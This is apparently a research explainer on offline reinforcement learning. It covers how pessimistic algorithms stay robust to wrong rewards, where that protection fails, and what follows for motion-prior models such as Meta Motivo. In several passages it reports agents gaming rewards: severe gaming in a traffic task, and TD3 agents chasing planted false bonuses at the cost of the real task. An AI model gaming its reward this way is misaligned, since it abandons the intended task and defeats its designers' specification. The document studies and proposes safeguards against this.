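An offline agent can't test what happens after an action its data doesn't contain. Many offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they assign a low value to anything that leads away from the data. ATAC, for example, lets its value estimates fall to twice the worst total the rewards could produce. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of −1 at every step gives a discounted total of −100, so estimates can fall to −200. The hopper's data contains no falls, so the agent may value falling below −100 and prefer to hop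 forever, even if it receives −1 for every hop.

Li and colleagues call this preference a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the supplied reward among policies that, in the long run, stay within the data. If all these policies do well on the true reward, the choice of supplied reward hardly matters.

The data must therefore leave a policy few ways to behave badly while staying within it. In most of the hopper and walker datasets, the longest episodes also have the highest true returns because bad movement soon ends in a fall. Expert data has a similar effect, since a policy can stay within it only by acting like the expert.

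Copying recorded actions does not give the same protection. If a recorded episode stopped just before a disaster, an agent that copies it may take actions that each look normal but together lead to the disaster. A pessimistic agent avoids that sequence because it ends in a situation the data doesn't cover.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect on 15 robot-arm tasks. With random or negated rewards, failed attempts, which lasted 500 steps, generally collected far more reward than successful ones. Two pessimistic algorithms still mostly matched or beat an agent that copied the data. In the data, success counted as a state that lasts forever, whereas failed attempts stopped.

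The researchers also used the true reward for some of the tuning behind these results. For each dataset and wrong reward, they tried up to four settings of most algorithms and kept the one that scored best under the true reward.

### Where the protection fails

The cheetah, a two-legged runner, can easily stay within the data because all its recorded episodes last 1,000 steps, however well or badly it runs. Agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour in the data. When the data mixed mediocre and expert runs, performance fell as the reward became less like the true one.

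Varied data causes the same problem for simulated robots that can fall. Some of the hopper and walker datasets come from many policies at different stages of training, so they contain many ways to stay upright. On the varied hopper data, hoppers trained by ATAC with each wrong reward still stayed up for about 900 steps. But agents trained with wrong rewards generally scored worse than those trained with the true one, because they had learned to avoid falling without learning the rest of the task.

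Other studies agree about when the reward matters. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) found that replacing rewards with zero or a constant clearly hurt agents that had to reach random goals in a maze. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that many standard datasets give similar or better results without the true rewards, but that highly varied or multi-task data needs them. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the three wrong rewards to screen datasets. If an agent does well with them, the dataset is no use for comparing methods that learn rewards.

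### When the right reward is ignored too

A negated reward might be a mistake, or the user might want the hopper to move backwards. The algorithm receives the same numbers in both cases, so an agent that resists the mistake also resists the request. Li and colleagues warn that if the data favours behaviour the user doesn't want, even a correct reward will not produce the intended behaviour. They add that relabelling the data with new rewards can't easily correct this bias.

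An evaluation has to include correct rewards for unusual behaviour as well as wrong rewards. Suppose an agent scores 80 on the intended goal with zero reward and 85 with the correct reward. Most of its success comes from the data, and it would probably respond just as weakly if the user wanted something else. A large gap between the two scores would show that the agent follows its reward, but also that a wrong reward could do more damage.

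### How far the results reach motion priors

The reference policies in the ORPO tests were already competent at their tasks. The driving model merges into traffic and the insulin controller keeps patients fairly healthy, so a policy that stays close to either one can't do very badly. Staying close to motion capture data doesn't guarantee this, because the recorded people were mostly doing other tasks.

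Meta Motivo's recordings also resemble the varied datasets more than the expert ones, because they contain many ways to stay upright. If the survival results carry over, a wrong reward would usually produce movement that looks natural but isn't what was wanted. The comparison is loose, because Meta Motivo trains in a simulator and can learn about situations its recordings don't cover.

The penalty strength that suited the pandemic task allowed severe gaming in the traffic task. This is a more direct warning for Meta Motivo, which applies one strength to every reward.

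Reward inference would also respond differently to the three useless rewards. With a plain average over stored states, negating the reward reverses the latent, so the humanoid would probably behave quite differently. A reward of zero gives a latent of zero, which selects no behaviour. Random rewards give almost the same latent as a constant reward, and that latent represents the average of the stored experience.

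A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test that gives a behavioural foundation model a deliberately wrong reward and scores the result on the right one. Meta Motivo's success ratings covered only its standard rewards.

The closest tests on simulated bodies do not use a motion prior. Opryshko and colleagues added false bonuses to three standard control tasks. A robot arm earned 50 points for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. A four-legged body earned a bonus for hitting the ground hard while moving forwards, and a simulated cheetah earned one for running fast with its front end low. Ordinary TD3 agents pursued the bonuses at the expense of the real tasks.

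The proposed safeguard first learns a model of the reward from random movement, which rarely triggers a bonus. When a new experience has a surprising reward, the method trains one copy of the agent with that experience and another without it, then scores both using what it has learned so far. If including the experience lowers the score, the method discards it. The resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, though training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as with TD3.

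This would not stop a humanoid from diving along the floor to earn a speed reward, because the dive earns what any model of that reward would predict for its speed. A motion prior might detect the dive but not a humanoid that earns a false bonus by holding an ordinary pose. The same false bonuses could test a behavioural foundation model if its stored states include some that earn them.
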